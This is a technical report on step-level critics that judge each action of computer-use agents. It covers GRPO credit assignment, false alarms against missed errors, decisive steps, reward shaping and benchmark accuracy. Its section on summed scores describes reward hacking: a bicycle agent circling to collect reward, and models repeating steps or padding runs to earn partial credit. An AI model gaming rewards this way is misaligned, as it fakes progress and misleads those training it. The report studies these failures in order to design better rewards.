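# Step-Level Critics for Computer-Use Agents: Accuracy of Per-Step Feedback and Its Effect on Task Success

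## Computer-use agents and the critics that judge each step

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer or phone by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. A step-level critic is a model that judges those actions one at a time. Developers use critics to steer agents while they work, to select good training examples, and to assign rewards in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts tasks and training makes rewarded actions more likely. A critic that judges single steps more accurately can leave the share of finished tasks unchanged or even lower it, although feedback on every action should teach an agent more than a pass or fail at the end.

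### The agent's loop

The agent starts with a user's instruction and a screenshot. It picks an action, the computer carries it out, and the agent receives a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. An action usually consists of a sentence of stated intent ("click the Back button") and a mouse or keyboard event, often with pixel coordinates, as *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes. The event can fail to match the stated intent. Screenshots take up a lot of a model's limited input, so agents tend to keep a text record of everything they did but only the last few screenshots. In *Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's agent model GUI-Owl typically kept one to three.

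A step is one action together with the screens before and after it. A trajectory is all the steps in one attempt.

A user has a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc, a free counterpart of Excel, with an empty column headed "Seq No." The user wants the column filled with "No. 1", "No. 2" and so on down to the last row, and the file saved. The run below is an illustration, but its mishap comes from a real trajectory that Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*.

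| Step | Action | Next screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click the first empty cell under "Seq No." | The cell is active |
| 2 | Type "No. 1", press Enter | The value appears |
| 3 | Type "No. 2", press Enter | The value appears |
| 4 | Drag across the two filled cells | Both cells are highlighted |
| 5 | Aim for the fill handle (the small square at the corner of the highlighted cells) but click the desktop's "Activities" button | An overview of open windows covers the spreadsheet |
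| 6 | Press Esc | The spreadsheet is back, both cells still highlighted |
| 7 | Drag across the same two cells again | Nothing has changed |
| 8 | Drag the fill handle down to the last row | The column fills with numbers |
| 9 | Press Ctrl+S | The file is up to date on disk |
| 10 | Declare the task complete | The run ends |

Step 5 is a wrong click, step 6 a recovery and step 7 redundant. The rest is competent work.

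Ten-step tasks are ordinary in this research. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, has 361 tasks on a Linux virtual machine. The research organisation Epoch AI reported that most of them can be done in fewer than ten actions, while about 12% need more than 20. Newer benchmarks contain trajectories of hundreds of steps.

### One reward at the end

OSWorld scores an attempt by the final state of the machine, regardless of the steps the agent took to reach it. For a spreadsheet task, for example, a script might open the saved file, check a column and return pass or fail. This is an outcome reward, a single reward for the whole trajectory. An agent's task success rate is the share of benchmark tasks it completes.

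Training turns rewards into lessons through a quantity called the advantage: how much better than average an action or a trajectory did. A common way to compute it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* out of *G* earned the reward *R<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

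$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the actions of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the agent tries the spreadsheet task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges advantages when nearly all attempts have the same outcome, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single success in eight would have an advantage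 of about +2.65.

The formula doesn't distinguish between steps. The run in the table succeeded, so all ten of its steps get the same +1.73, including both the stray click on "Activities" and the drag that filled the column. When a run fails, an outcome reward penalizes its sensible steps along with the rest. Shang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting. It sensibly opened the settings and then the privacy section, but these steps are penalized because it never turned the setting on.

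Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a success or a failure. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to sparse rewards, since the agent gets only one signal, at the end, for all its decisions. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), treats credit assignment as the core bottleneck in this kind of training. With enough attempts, much of the error in assigning credit averages out, because stray clicks should appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones. But attempts are slow to collect, and Shang and colleagues gathered about 92 trajectories an hour with 15 environments running at once.

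### Value functions, trajectory judges and step-level critics

The conventional remedy is a learned value function, a second model that trains alongside the agent and predicts how much reward the agent will collect from the current state onward. If the prediction rises after a step, the step probably helped. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the value function for two reasons. The value function is typically about as large as the agent, so it needs comparable memory and computation, and when the reward arrives only at the end, it is hard to train predictions that are accurate at every point. *GraphHCA* (2026) raises the same two objections for long agent tasks.

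A step-level critic takes a different route. It looks at the evidence on the screen, draws on general knowledge of how software works, and judges the step by a verdict, a score or written feedback. It can do this without any record of how this particular agent's earlier attempts turned out. (Texts on reinforcement learning often use "critic" for the value function, as in "actor-critic methods". That is a different thing.)

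A trajectory judge reads a whole attempt and decides, as OSWorld's script does, whether the agent completed the task. Ye and colleagues use one model to label each step good, neutral or harmful and another to judge the whole attempt. The two judgments are not interchangeable. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of human labels from a team at Tencent, describes trajectory success and step correctness as "orthogonal" and deliberately includes bad steps from successful runs and good steps from failed ones.

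The idea of supervising steps came from mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final answer alone. The two gave similar rates of wrong answers, but keeping faulty reasoning rare among correct answers required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems, using 800,000 human labels of individual steps, and found that feedback on steps clearly beat feedback on final answers.

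### When the critic judges, and what it sees

A pre-execution critic judges a proposed action before the computer carries it out. Lee and colleagues favour this because many actions on a screen are irreversible, and a verdict is of limited use once the agent has, for example, sent an email. The drawback is that the critic has to guess the result. Their critic, HiViG, receives the screenshot with a marker drawn exactly where the click would land. It identifies what is under the marker, predicts how the screen will change, and checks the action against the user's instruction.

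That gives it a fair chance of catching the wrong click at step 5. The marker would be on the "Activities" button, while the agent's stated intent was to use the fill handle. A critic that relies mainly on the stated intent would approve the click, since using the fill handle is the right idea. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues hid the intent in 30% of the training examples for judging actions.

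*VisCritic* (2026) can score candidate actions in advance using predicted screens, but its recommended mode waits until after the action and compares the previous screen with the real new one, so no prediction is needed. At step 5 that comparison is easy because a window overview has replaced the spreadsheet.

One more screenshot is sometimes not enough to judge a step. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) observes that a step can look reasonable while it is already leading the run astray, with consequences that appear only several steps later. A useful step can also look wrong at first. For example, typing just two values at steps 2 and 3 looks incomplete until step 8 extends them into a series.

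A hindsight critic judges a step after the fact, with later screens available. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that reads the whole trajectory. It condenses every step into a few lines of text, goes back to individual screenshots to answer specific questions, and finally classifies each step. A critic like this could see that the agent undid the stray click and that no later step depended on it, but it could not have prevented the click.

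Wan and colleagues found that a judge's verdicts on whole trajectories got worse as they added more screenshots from the same run, even though the input always included the decisive one. This is why SeekJudge looks at one or two screenshots at a time. Shang and colleagues limit the evidence differently, by dividing a trajectory into groups of steps that pursue the same subgoal and judging the steps in each group together.

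### What the critic returns, and what "good" means

A critic's simplest output is a verdict of good or bad. A score can also be used to rank several candidate actions or as a reward. Text can explain what went wrong, which Lee and colleagues argue matters a great deal for live guidance, because if every click the agent proposes is wrong, the highest-scoring one is still wrong, and the score doesn't show where to click instead. Reinforcement learning needs a number, so SeekJudge sorts steps into nine classes and assigns each class a fixed score, from +0.15 for completing part of the task down to −0.15 for a wrong action or a false claim to have finished.

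An action can do exactly what the agent intended and still be a bad idea. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses two critics for this reason. One assesses whether a proposed action is likely to make progress, and the other compares two consecutive screens to check whether the action worked. Shang and colleagues use one critic for both judgments but keep them separate. If an agent successfully types the wrong value, for example, the critic labels the step both "completed" and "harmful".

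Even among definitions that ask about usefulness, the standards differ:

- *CUARewardBench* counts a step as correct if it raises the probability that the attempt will succeed, and as incorrect if it lowers it. Redundant steps change nothing, and because annotators found them hard to identify reliably, the benchmark mostly leaves them out.
- In Wan and colleagues' human labels, a step is an error only if it damages the outcome of the task or if some later step builds on what it got wrong. Detours from which the agent recovers pass as correct. SeekJudge's nine classes approximate this rule, although they also treat pointless repetition as an error.
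- Shang and colleagues ask how much the step contributes to its subgoal and turn the answer into a score between 0 and 1, which they then multiply by a score for the whole subgoal.

Here is how the three odd steps of the spreadsheet run would probably fare, with the scores for single actions before any further weighting.

| Step | *CUARewardBench* | SeekJudge's classes | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
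| 5: stray click | Incorrect | Counts as correct (off path, −0.05) | Harmful, 0 |
| 6: Esc | Correct | Counts as correct (error correction, +0.05) | Useful and efficient, 0.8 |
| 7: repeated drag | Neither, mostly unlabelled | Counts as an error (meaningless, −0.05) | Redundant, 0.2 |

The stray click is an error in two columns and acceptable in the third, where the harmless repetition is the error. Each label is correct under its own standard. A click that the agent undid a second later matters to someone who wants a faster agent, but it matters little to someone who wants to know why an attempt failed. A critic trained to one standard will look inaccurate when judged by another, and rewards based on different standards will teach agents different habits.

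### Three uses

The most direct use of a critic is to guide the agent during a run. In the trials of *OS-Oracle* (2025), the agent proposes an action, and if the critic rejects it, the agent tries again, up to three times, before the run continues. HiViG's written feedback gives the agent a reason to choose a different action. In another method, best-of-N, the agent samples N candidate actions and carries out the one the critic scores highest. A critic that sees the real next screen can't stop an action before it is carried out, but it can still tell the agent to retry or go back.

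Developers also use critics to filter training data. Ye and colleagues have their agent generate trajectories, use judgments of individual steps and whole trajectories to remove errors, and train the agent on what remains, so the agent never receives the critic's feedback directly.

In reinforcement learning, the critic's score can serve as a process reward, which is a reward for a single step. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses process rewards. It normalises the step scores across all attempts in the group, as the formula above does for whole attempts, and sets each step's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end of the attempt. The stray click and the successful drag can then get different advantages, though each still includes the scores of later steps. Critic scores may replace the outcome reward or supplement it, and researchers have tried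 several formulas for combining the two.

### Step fidelity

Step fidelity is how closely a critic's verdicts on single steps match careful human labels. A critic's mistakes are either false alarms, where it judges a good step bad, or missed errors, where it judges a bad step good.

CUARewardBench has human labels for 346 key steps, 182 good and 164 bad. The table shows how GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, performed as a critic with one standard prompt. The counts are calculated from the rates Shang and colleagues list.

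| | Humans: good step | Humans: bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Critic: good step | 168 | 63 missed errors |
| Critic: bad step | 14 false alarms | 101 |

The critic agrees with the humans on 269 of the 346 steps, or 78%. But it is lenient, objecting to only 8% of the good steps and accepting 38% of the bad ones. With a different prompt, the same model raised 64 false alarms and missed only 23 errors. Overall agreement was nearly the same, at 75%, but an agent using this version would receive far more objections to good steps.

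A critic's usefulness also depends on the mix of good and bad steps. CUARewardBench is almost evenly balanced because its makers chose key steps of both kinds. Wan and colleagues labelled every step in 278 trajectories and found only about 500 errors among more than 5,000 steps. On such data, a critic that approved everything would agree with the human labels about nine times in ten but catch no errors. The lenient version of GPT-5 would do better, but not by as much as its 8% false-alarm rate suggests. If its error rates stayed the same on 4,500 good steps and 500 bad ones, it would catch about 308 errors and raise about 346 false alarms, so more than half of its objections would be wrong.

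## Theory: when better step judgments raise task success and when they lower it

A single wrong action can make a computer-use agent fail a task. Suppose an agent performs each step correctly 97% of the time, its errors are independent, and it can never undo one. It finishes 0.97<sup>30</sup>, or 40%, of its 30-step tasks. If it performs 99% of steps correctly, it finishes 74%. A critic would produce this improvement if it led the agent to avoid two of every three errors and had no other effect. The gain is smaller on ten-step tasks (from 74% to 90%) and slightly larger on 50-step tasks (from 22% to 61%).

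### Errors that compound and errors that cluster

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a model of this kind fits real agents fairly well. Ord used results from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. Success declined with task length roughly as if the agent had a fixed chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. On this model, an agent that finishes half of its one-hour tasks finishes a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

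Ord suggests that the pattern arises because a task consists of many subtasks, failures in them are independent, and the agent must succeed in all of them. The last condition often doesn't hold for desktop agents, because they can recover from a failed step. In the spreadsheet run, the agent clicked the wrong button, pressed Esc and carried on. If an agent with 97% per-step reliability repaired half of its errors unaided, it would finish 64% of 30-step tasks. A critic that fixed two thirds of the remaining errors would raise this to 86%, a gain of 22 percentage points, compared with 34 if the agent repaired none of its own errors. A critic that caught only the errors the agent was about to notice anyway would not raise the success rate.

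Whether errors are independent matters even more. Suppose an agent's runs are 30 steps long, and nine runs in ten are flawless while the tenth contains nine errors. The agent still gets 97% of steps right, but it finishes 90% of its tasks. If a critic fixed two thirds of the errors at random, 99% of steps would be correct, yet success would rise only to 90.3%, because the critic would rarely fix all nine errors in the same run.

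Small computer-use agents show signs of such clustering. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, one agent's failed runs were about 2.5 times as long as its successful ones and another's about 2.8 times, and failed runs contained more repeated actions. Clustering can also make a critic's feedback more useful. If an agent would otherwise click the same unresponsive button nine times, one objection after the first click could prevent the other eight.

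Researchers haven't settled whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found a declining one for every model. But some tasks are harder per minute than others, and the long tasks that agents finish may mostly be easier ones. That would make the rate appear to decline even if it were constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves researchers usually fit to success against task length can't rule out even a rising rate. Zhao then compared repeated runs of the same tasks. In an older METR dataset, the results for five frontier models were evidence against a flat or declining rate, under assumptions that the data can't verify. In a newer dataset, the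 answer depended on the source of the human times. The figures of 40% and 74% are therefore a reference point, and the real gain from fewer errors could be larger or smaller.

### When false alarms outweigh the errors caught

Real critics also flag some good steps as errors, and the fewer errors an agent makes, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. For example, if a critic flags 12.2% of good steps and misses 26.1% of errors, about three in five of its flags are wrong when the agent errs on 10% of steps, and about five in six when it errs on 3%.

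A critic's effect on task success depends on how the agent responds to its feedback. The repair rate is the share of caught errors that the agent corrects, and the spoil rate is the share of false alarms that lead it to replace a good action with a bad one. The illustration below assumes a repair rate of 50% and a spoil rate of 20%. The last row also assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't undo them.

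| Per 100 steps | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the critic | 10 | 3 |
| False alarms | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| Errors caught | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Errors repaired | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Good steps spoiled | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Errors with the critic | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Success on ten-step tasks | 35% → 41% | 74% → 65% |

The critic helps if it causes more repairs than spoiled steps, that is, if errors caught times the repair rate exceed false alarms times the spoil rate:

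$$e\,(1-m)\,\rho \;>\; (1-e)\,f\,\sigma$$

Here *e* is the agent's error rate, *m* the share of errors the critic misses, *f* its false-alarm rate, *ρ* the repair rate and *σ* the spoil rate. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal when the agent errs on 6.2% of its steps. The critic helps agents that err more often than that and harms those that err less.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive the equivalent condition for whole runs. Their critic predicts during a run whether the attempt will fail, and if so it interrupts. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and *d* the share of successes that they turn into failures. The change in the success rate is then

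$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if *p* exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a 50-task pilot on simulated household chores, a small agent failed about 89% of the time, with *r* around 12% and *d* around 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. If an agent with the same *r* and *d* failed only 70% of its tasks, it would lose about eight points.

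Interruptions are less likely to help agents that already succeed often. The system in *CURA* (2026) solved 290 of 361 computer-use tasks. At that success rate, interruptions would help only if the rate at which they rescue failing runs (*r*) were more than four times the rate at which they ruin successful ones (*d*). Even if they never ruined a run, rescuing 12% of failures would raise the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues argue that *r* and *d* depend mainly on how the agent responds to correction and less on the critic's accuracy. In their live trials, an accurate critic greatly reduced one agent's task success.

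A critic that scores higher on a test can still lead to lower task success. Suppose critic A is the one above, and critic B misses 10% of errors but raises false alarms on 20% of good steps. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad steps, A is right 81% of the time and B 85%. The next table compares the two critics on the same agents, with the same repair and spoil rates.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
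|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 81% | 85% |
| Objecting to the weaker agent's steps: change in errors per 100 steps | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Objecting to the stronger agent's steps: change in errors per 100 steps | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Choosing between two of the stronger agent's candidates: share of good steps | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Filtering the stronger agent's steps for training: errors among the steps kept | 0.9% | 0.4% |

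B is the worse critic for interrupting either agent, but the better one for the other two uses. In best-of-N, a false alarm does no damage by itself. With two candidates, the critic's choice matters only when one is good and the other bad, and any critic that then picks the good one more than half the time beats a random choice, however strong the agent is. If the critic decides ties by a coin flip, its chance of picking the good one equals its accuracy on a balanced test. However, the two candidates have to be independent. An agent that misreads a screen will often misread it the same way twice, leaving the critic no good candidate to choose. For whole runs, Vasudev and colleagues similarly recommend running the task several times and choosing among the finished attempts when the share of successes that interruptions ruin is larger than the share of failures they rescue.

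When a critic filters training data, a false alarm only discards a good example, so a strict critic is usually better as long as enough data remains.

False alarms also use up steps. In *CURA*, the last 25 steps of the strong system's budget added only 1.1 points to its success rate, so a few needless retries would have hurt it little. A 7-billion-parameter agent's failures on the same tasks clustered at the step limit. An agent like that makes many errors that need catching, but it has few steps to spare for false alarms.

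### Decisive steps

Some steps matter more than others. If the agent in the spreadsheet example declares the task complete without saving, it fails, no matter how well it filled the column.

A 20-step task might have two decisive steps and 18 routine ones where errors are easy to repair. A critic that is right 90% of the time on every step judges both decisive steps correctly 81% of the time. A second critic is right 95% of the time on routine steps but only 60% on decisive ones. Its average accuracy is higher, at 91.5%, but it judges both decisive steps correctly only 36% of the time.

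Suppose the agent gets each decisive step right 80% of the time, and the repair and spoil rates are the same as before. It finishes 64% of its tasks without a critic and 76% with the first critic. With the second critic, which has the higher average score, it finishes 63%, slightly fewer than with no critic.

These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect a gap like this. *Step-level Optimization* reports that failures concentrate in a few high-risk moments, and some of these are the plausible-looking wrong turns described earlier. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that on one set of failed runs by teams of agents, a GPT-4o judge identified the agent responsible in about 60% of cases but the step where things went wrong in only 7%.

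In training, a critic's mistakes on routine steps do less damage if they are random, because they partly cancel out over many attempts. But if the critic regularly approves the same wrong choice at a decisive step, it keeps pushing the agent toward that choice, and collecting more attempts doesn't fix this.

### Scores that add up

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards. If the rewards are a critic's raw scores, the sum depends on the number of steps as well as their quality. Eight efficient steps that score 0.8 each total 6.4, while thirty wandering steps that score 0.4 each total 12. A careful human might give the same scores, so a more accurate critic wouldn't solve the problem. Adding a reward of 1 for finishing the task wouldn't solve it either. If only the efficient run finished, that reward would have to exceed 5.6 for the efficient run to have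 the higher total.

The problem is older than language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), recounts an example from the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Similarly, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps of a solution and collect partial credit each time.

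GRPO with process rewards removes part of the problem, because it subtracts the group's average score from each step's score. If the two runs above make up a group, the average is 0.48. Every step of the short run then counts in its favour, and every step of the long run counts against it. But the agent can still gain by adding steps that score above average, such as reopening a menu that the critic always scores highly. Averaging a run's step scores instead of adding them has a similar weakness. A run of eight steps that averages 0.6 can reach 0.8 if the agent adds 16 trivial steps that score 0.9 each.

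Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns every state *s* of the environment a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and rewards a step with the change in potential:

$$F(s_{t-1}, s_t) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 1, no discounting, the rewards over a run of *T* steps add up to

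$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\bigr] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

This sum telescopes because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. A bicycle that rides in a circle gains potential on one half of the loop and loses it on the other. The method also sets the potential of the final state to zero, so every run from the same start collects the same total, −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), whatever its length.

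Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which behaviour is best, because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), and so leaves their ranking unchanged. They also proved that any shaping reward of another form makes the wrong behaviour optimal in some environment.

A reward whose total is the same for every run can still speed up learning, because the agent finds out right after a step whether things got better or worse. The ideal potential is the reward that a perfect agent could still expect from each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly like an agent that starts with the potentials included in its value estimates, so shaping gives the agent a head start without changing its goal.

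But this benefit disappears if GRPO compares only the total rewards of whole attempts. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so their shaping totals are identical, and subtracting the group average cancels them. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the potential of the final state in *TEV*, where they trained agents on long command-line tasks. Their training environments use a hidden answer key to compute a potential between 0 and 1 for the agent's files after every turn. An attempt's reward is 1 if it passes, plus a quarter of its final potential. Eight failed attempts can now receive eight different rewards, and wandering still adds no reward because only the final state counts.

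Hu and colleagues note that this deliberately changes the objective. No failed attempt can outscore a successful one, but an agent that always fails can have a higher average score than one that sometimes succeeds. For example, an agent that passes 10% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.125 on average, while one that never passes but always gets 60% of the way earns 0.15.

Critics of computer-use agents rarely produce scores of this form. Shang and colleagues define the process reward as one score for every executed action, and their definition doesn't require the scores to cancel when the agent returns to an earlier state. In the spreadsheet run, the stray click and the Esc leave the agent back where it was, so a potential-based reward would total zero over the two steps. SeekJudge's scores for them, −0.05 and +0.05, also happen to total zero. On Shang and colleagues' scale,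 the stray click scores 0 and the recovery 0.8, so an agent that repeated the pair ten times would collect 8 points if training simply added the scores. (Shang and colleagues instead use them to adjust each step's advantage in GRPO.) A hindsight critic departs from the formula in another way, because its score for a step can depend on what the agent did later, which isn't possible for a difference between two potentials.

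*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) stops the total reward from growing with the number of steps by replacing each step's score with the difference between neighbouring scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a run the score of its worst step, so the efficient run is worth 0.8 and the wandering run 0.4. Every step up to the worst one receives that minimum as its return, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, the paper uses a smooth version that gives low scores most of the weight.

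Cheng and colleagues developed the rule for mathematics, where one wrong line usually invalidates everything after it. It suits desktop tasks less well. The stray click is the worst step in the spreadsheet run and scores 0 on Shang and colleagues' scale, so the rule would rate that successful run no higher than a hopeless one.

Rewards without the guarantee can still work. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics used simpler shaping rewards that lack it. A critic's raw scores might work too, but whoever uses them has to check that the agent is still learning the task.

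### Correct steps and useful steps

Even a critic whose scores match human judgments and can't be inflated may measure the wrong thing. Suppose a user wants a column numbered in this month's spreadsheet, but the agent opens last month's copy by mistake. The critic detects the mistake but scores the later steps on how well the agent carries them out.

| Step | Score for correctness | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
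|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 60% | |
| Open last month's copy | 0 | 10% | −50 points |
| Fill the column | 0.8 | 10% | 0 |
| Save the file | 0.8 | 5% | −5 points |
| Declare the task complete | 0 | 0% | −5 points |

Filling the column and saving the file are done competently, but they are part of an approach that will fail. Both steps score well on correctness, although neither brings the user's goal any closer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a process reward should instead measure progress, defined as how much a step changes the chance of eventual success. The table's last column shows this change.

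Progress has the telescoping form, with the chance of success as the potential, so the changes over a run add up to the final chance minus the initial one. In the table, they total −60 points. A successful run from the same start would total +40, whether it took ten steps or fifty. *CUARewardBench* uses a similar definition, counting a step as correct if it raises the chance of success, but it records only the direction of the change, so a step that lowers the chance by 50 points gets the same label as one that lowers it by five.

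Setlur and colleagues also distinguish progress from the chance of success itself, which earlier researchers had used as the reward. In one of their examples, one step lowers the chance by 5 points from a promising position, and another raises it by 20 points from a poor one. A search that ranks steps by the chance of success after each step, rather than by how much the step changed it, keeps the first and discards the second.

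Rewarding progress gives credit to good steps in failed runs. The agent that opened Chrome's privacy settings but never turned on "Do Not Track" had improved its chances of success by opening them, and a progress reward would encourage it to do so again. Rewarding progress also leaves room for exploration. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to find a solution. On a desktop, an agent could open two wrong menus before finding the right one, and a critic that scores correctness would penalise those steps.

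The chance of success depends on which model continues from that point. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and show that the agent itself is a poor choice. Training on outcomes already reinforces steps according to the agent's own progress, so measuring that progress separately adds nothing. If the prover is too weak or too strong, it fails or succeeds regardless of the step, so its results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. For example, suppose a step raises the agent's own chance of success from 20% to 40%. If the prover is the agent with four tries, keeping the best, the chance rises by 28 points, from 59% to 87%. With 32 tries, it rises by less than 0.1 points because success was already almost certain.

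A powerful critic that judges a step by whether it could still finish the task itself may not penalize a mistake that a weaker agent would never recover from. In the mathematics experiments of Setlur and colleagues, the smallest model they tried was the best prover for training both itself and a larger model. Progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% compared with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a fifth to a sixth of the data.

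Setlur and colleagues measured progress on mathematics problems by having the prover complete a partial solution many times to estimate its chance of success. This is easy when the state is just text, but a computer has to be restored to the same point before every attempt. Eight continuations from each step of a ten-step run would make 80 extra attempts, which are slow to collect. Most critics of computer-use agents therefore estimate a step's value from the screens.

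An easier substitute is to count subgoals. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) breaks each task into a few subgoals that reviewers can verify and defines progress as the change in the share completed. An agent can't earn credit by repeating itself, and a subgoal with missing or ambiguous evidence counts as incomplete. But the measure is coarse. Opening last month's spreadsheet would leave the count at zero, even though it makes failure almost certain.

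### What the experiments should find

A flat or falling task score alone isn't enough to identify which of these problems caused it. The problems differ in how they affect the length of runs, which agents the critic helps, and which steps it misjudges.

| Argument | What experiments should find if it holds |
|---|---|
| Errors compound | A critic that reduces step errors helps more on tasks of 30 to 50 steps than on short ones. If errors cluster, fixing scattered ones barely moves the score. |
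| False alarms | The same critic helps agents that err often and harms agents that rarely do. It is safer for choosing among candidates or filtering data than for interrupting. |
| Decisive steps | Accuracy on the steps that settle the outcome predicts task success better than average accuracy does. |
| Summed scores | During training, runs get longer and critic scores rise while task success stalls. Using score differences or the worst step reduces the effect. |
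| Progress | Rewards for raising the chance of success work better than rewards for correctness, and the most capable judge is not always the best teacher. |

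## Tests of critics against human labels of single steps

Whether a critic helps an agent depends partly on how many good steps it rejects and how many bad steps it accepts. Two benchmarks measure both against human labels. *CUARewardBench* has labels for 346 key steps from 272 trajectories. CUAStepBench, which Wan and colleagues built to test SeekJudge and other critics, has labels for every step of 278 trajectories. The top score is 81% on CUARewardBench and 46% on CUAStepBench, but the two are not directly comparable because they use different measures and different kinds of steps.

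### Key steps from OSWorld

*CUARewardBench* uses recorded OSWorld runs by seven agents, which completed between 25.9% and 50.8% of OSWorld tasks. It excludes tasks that no agent solved, tasks that at least eight of ten agent configurations solved, and runs of 25 or more steps. This leaves 139 successful and 133 failed runs across ten categories of desktop software.

Annotators then looked for key good steps, which greatly raise the chance of success but aren't the obvious thing to do, and key bad steps, which greatly lower that chance but look reasonable at the time. These are close to the decisive steps of the theory section. They are deliberately hard to judge, so that a critic can't score well by approving obvious clicks.

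Small models do little better than a coin flip. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, agreed with the annotators on 52.0% of steps with one prompt and 55.8% with another. GPT-5 reached 77.7% and 74.9%. Shang and colleagues obtained the best result, 81.3%, by judging steps in groups that share a subgoal. They used Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 67.3% and 70.8% on its own, so their procedure added 10 to 14 points without changing the model.

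Training a model to use a computer doesn't reliably make it a better critic. GUI-Owl-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-32B with extra training in computer use, scored 61.6% and 59.5% as a critic, while the original scored 61.7% and 64.0%. According to *CUARewardBench*, GUI-Owl-32B reasoned much more briefly before giving a verdict. The same kind of training did help at the 7B size, where the original model reasoned poorly. SE-WSM-7B was trained specifically to judge trajectories, but only on 43 Chrome tasks, and it scored slightly below its base model.

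With 346 steps, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about four points. The method of Shang and colleagues leads GPT-5 with its better prompt by 3.6 points, or about 12 steps. Shang and colleagues also used these steps to compare variants of their method, so part of the lead may come from fitting the method to the test.

### How the prompt shifts the errors

The two prompts come from earlier projects. The OpenCUA prompt includes the run only up to the step in question. The SE-WSM prompt includes the whole run, which makes the model a hindsight critic, and the model must also identify redundant steps, the first error and what the agent should have done instead. The table restates the results of Shang and colleagues as false alarms and missed errors.

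| Critic | Prompt | Agreement with humans | False alarms (share of good steps) | Missed errors (share of bad steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenCUA | 77.7% | 7.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 | SE-WSM | 74.9% | 35.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | OpenCUA | 67.3% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SE-WSM | 70.8% | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | OpenCUA | 63.3% | 33.0% | 40.9% |
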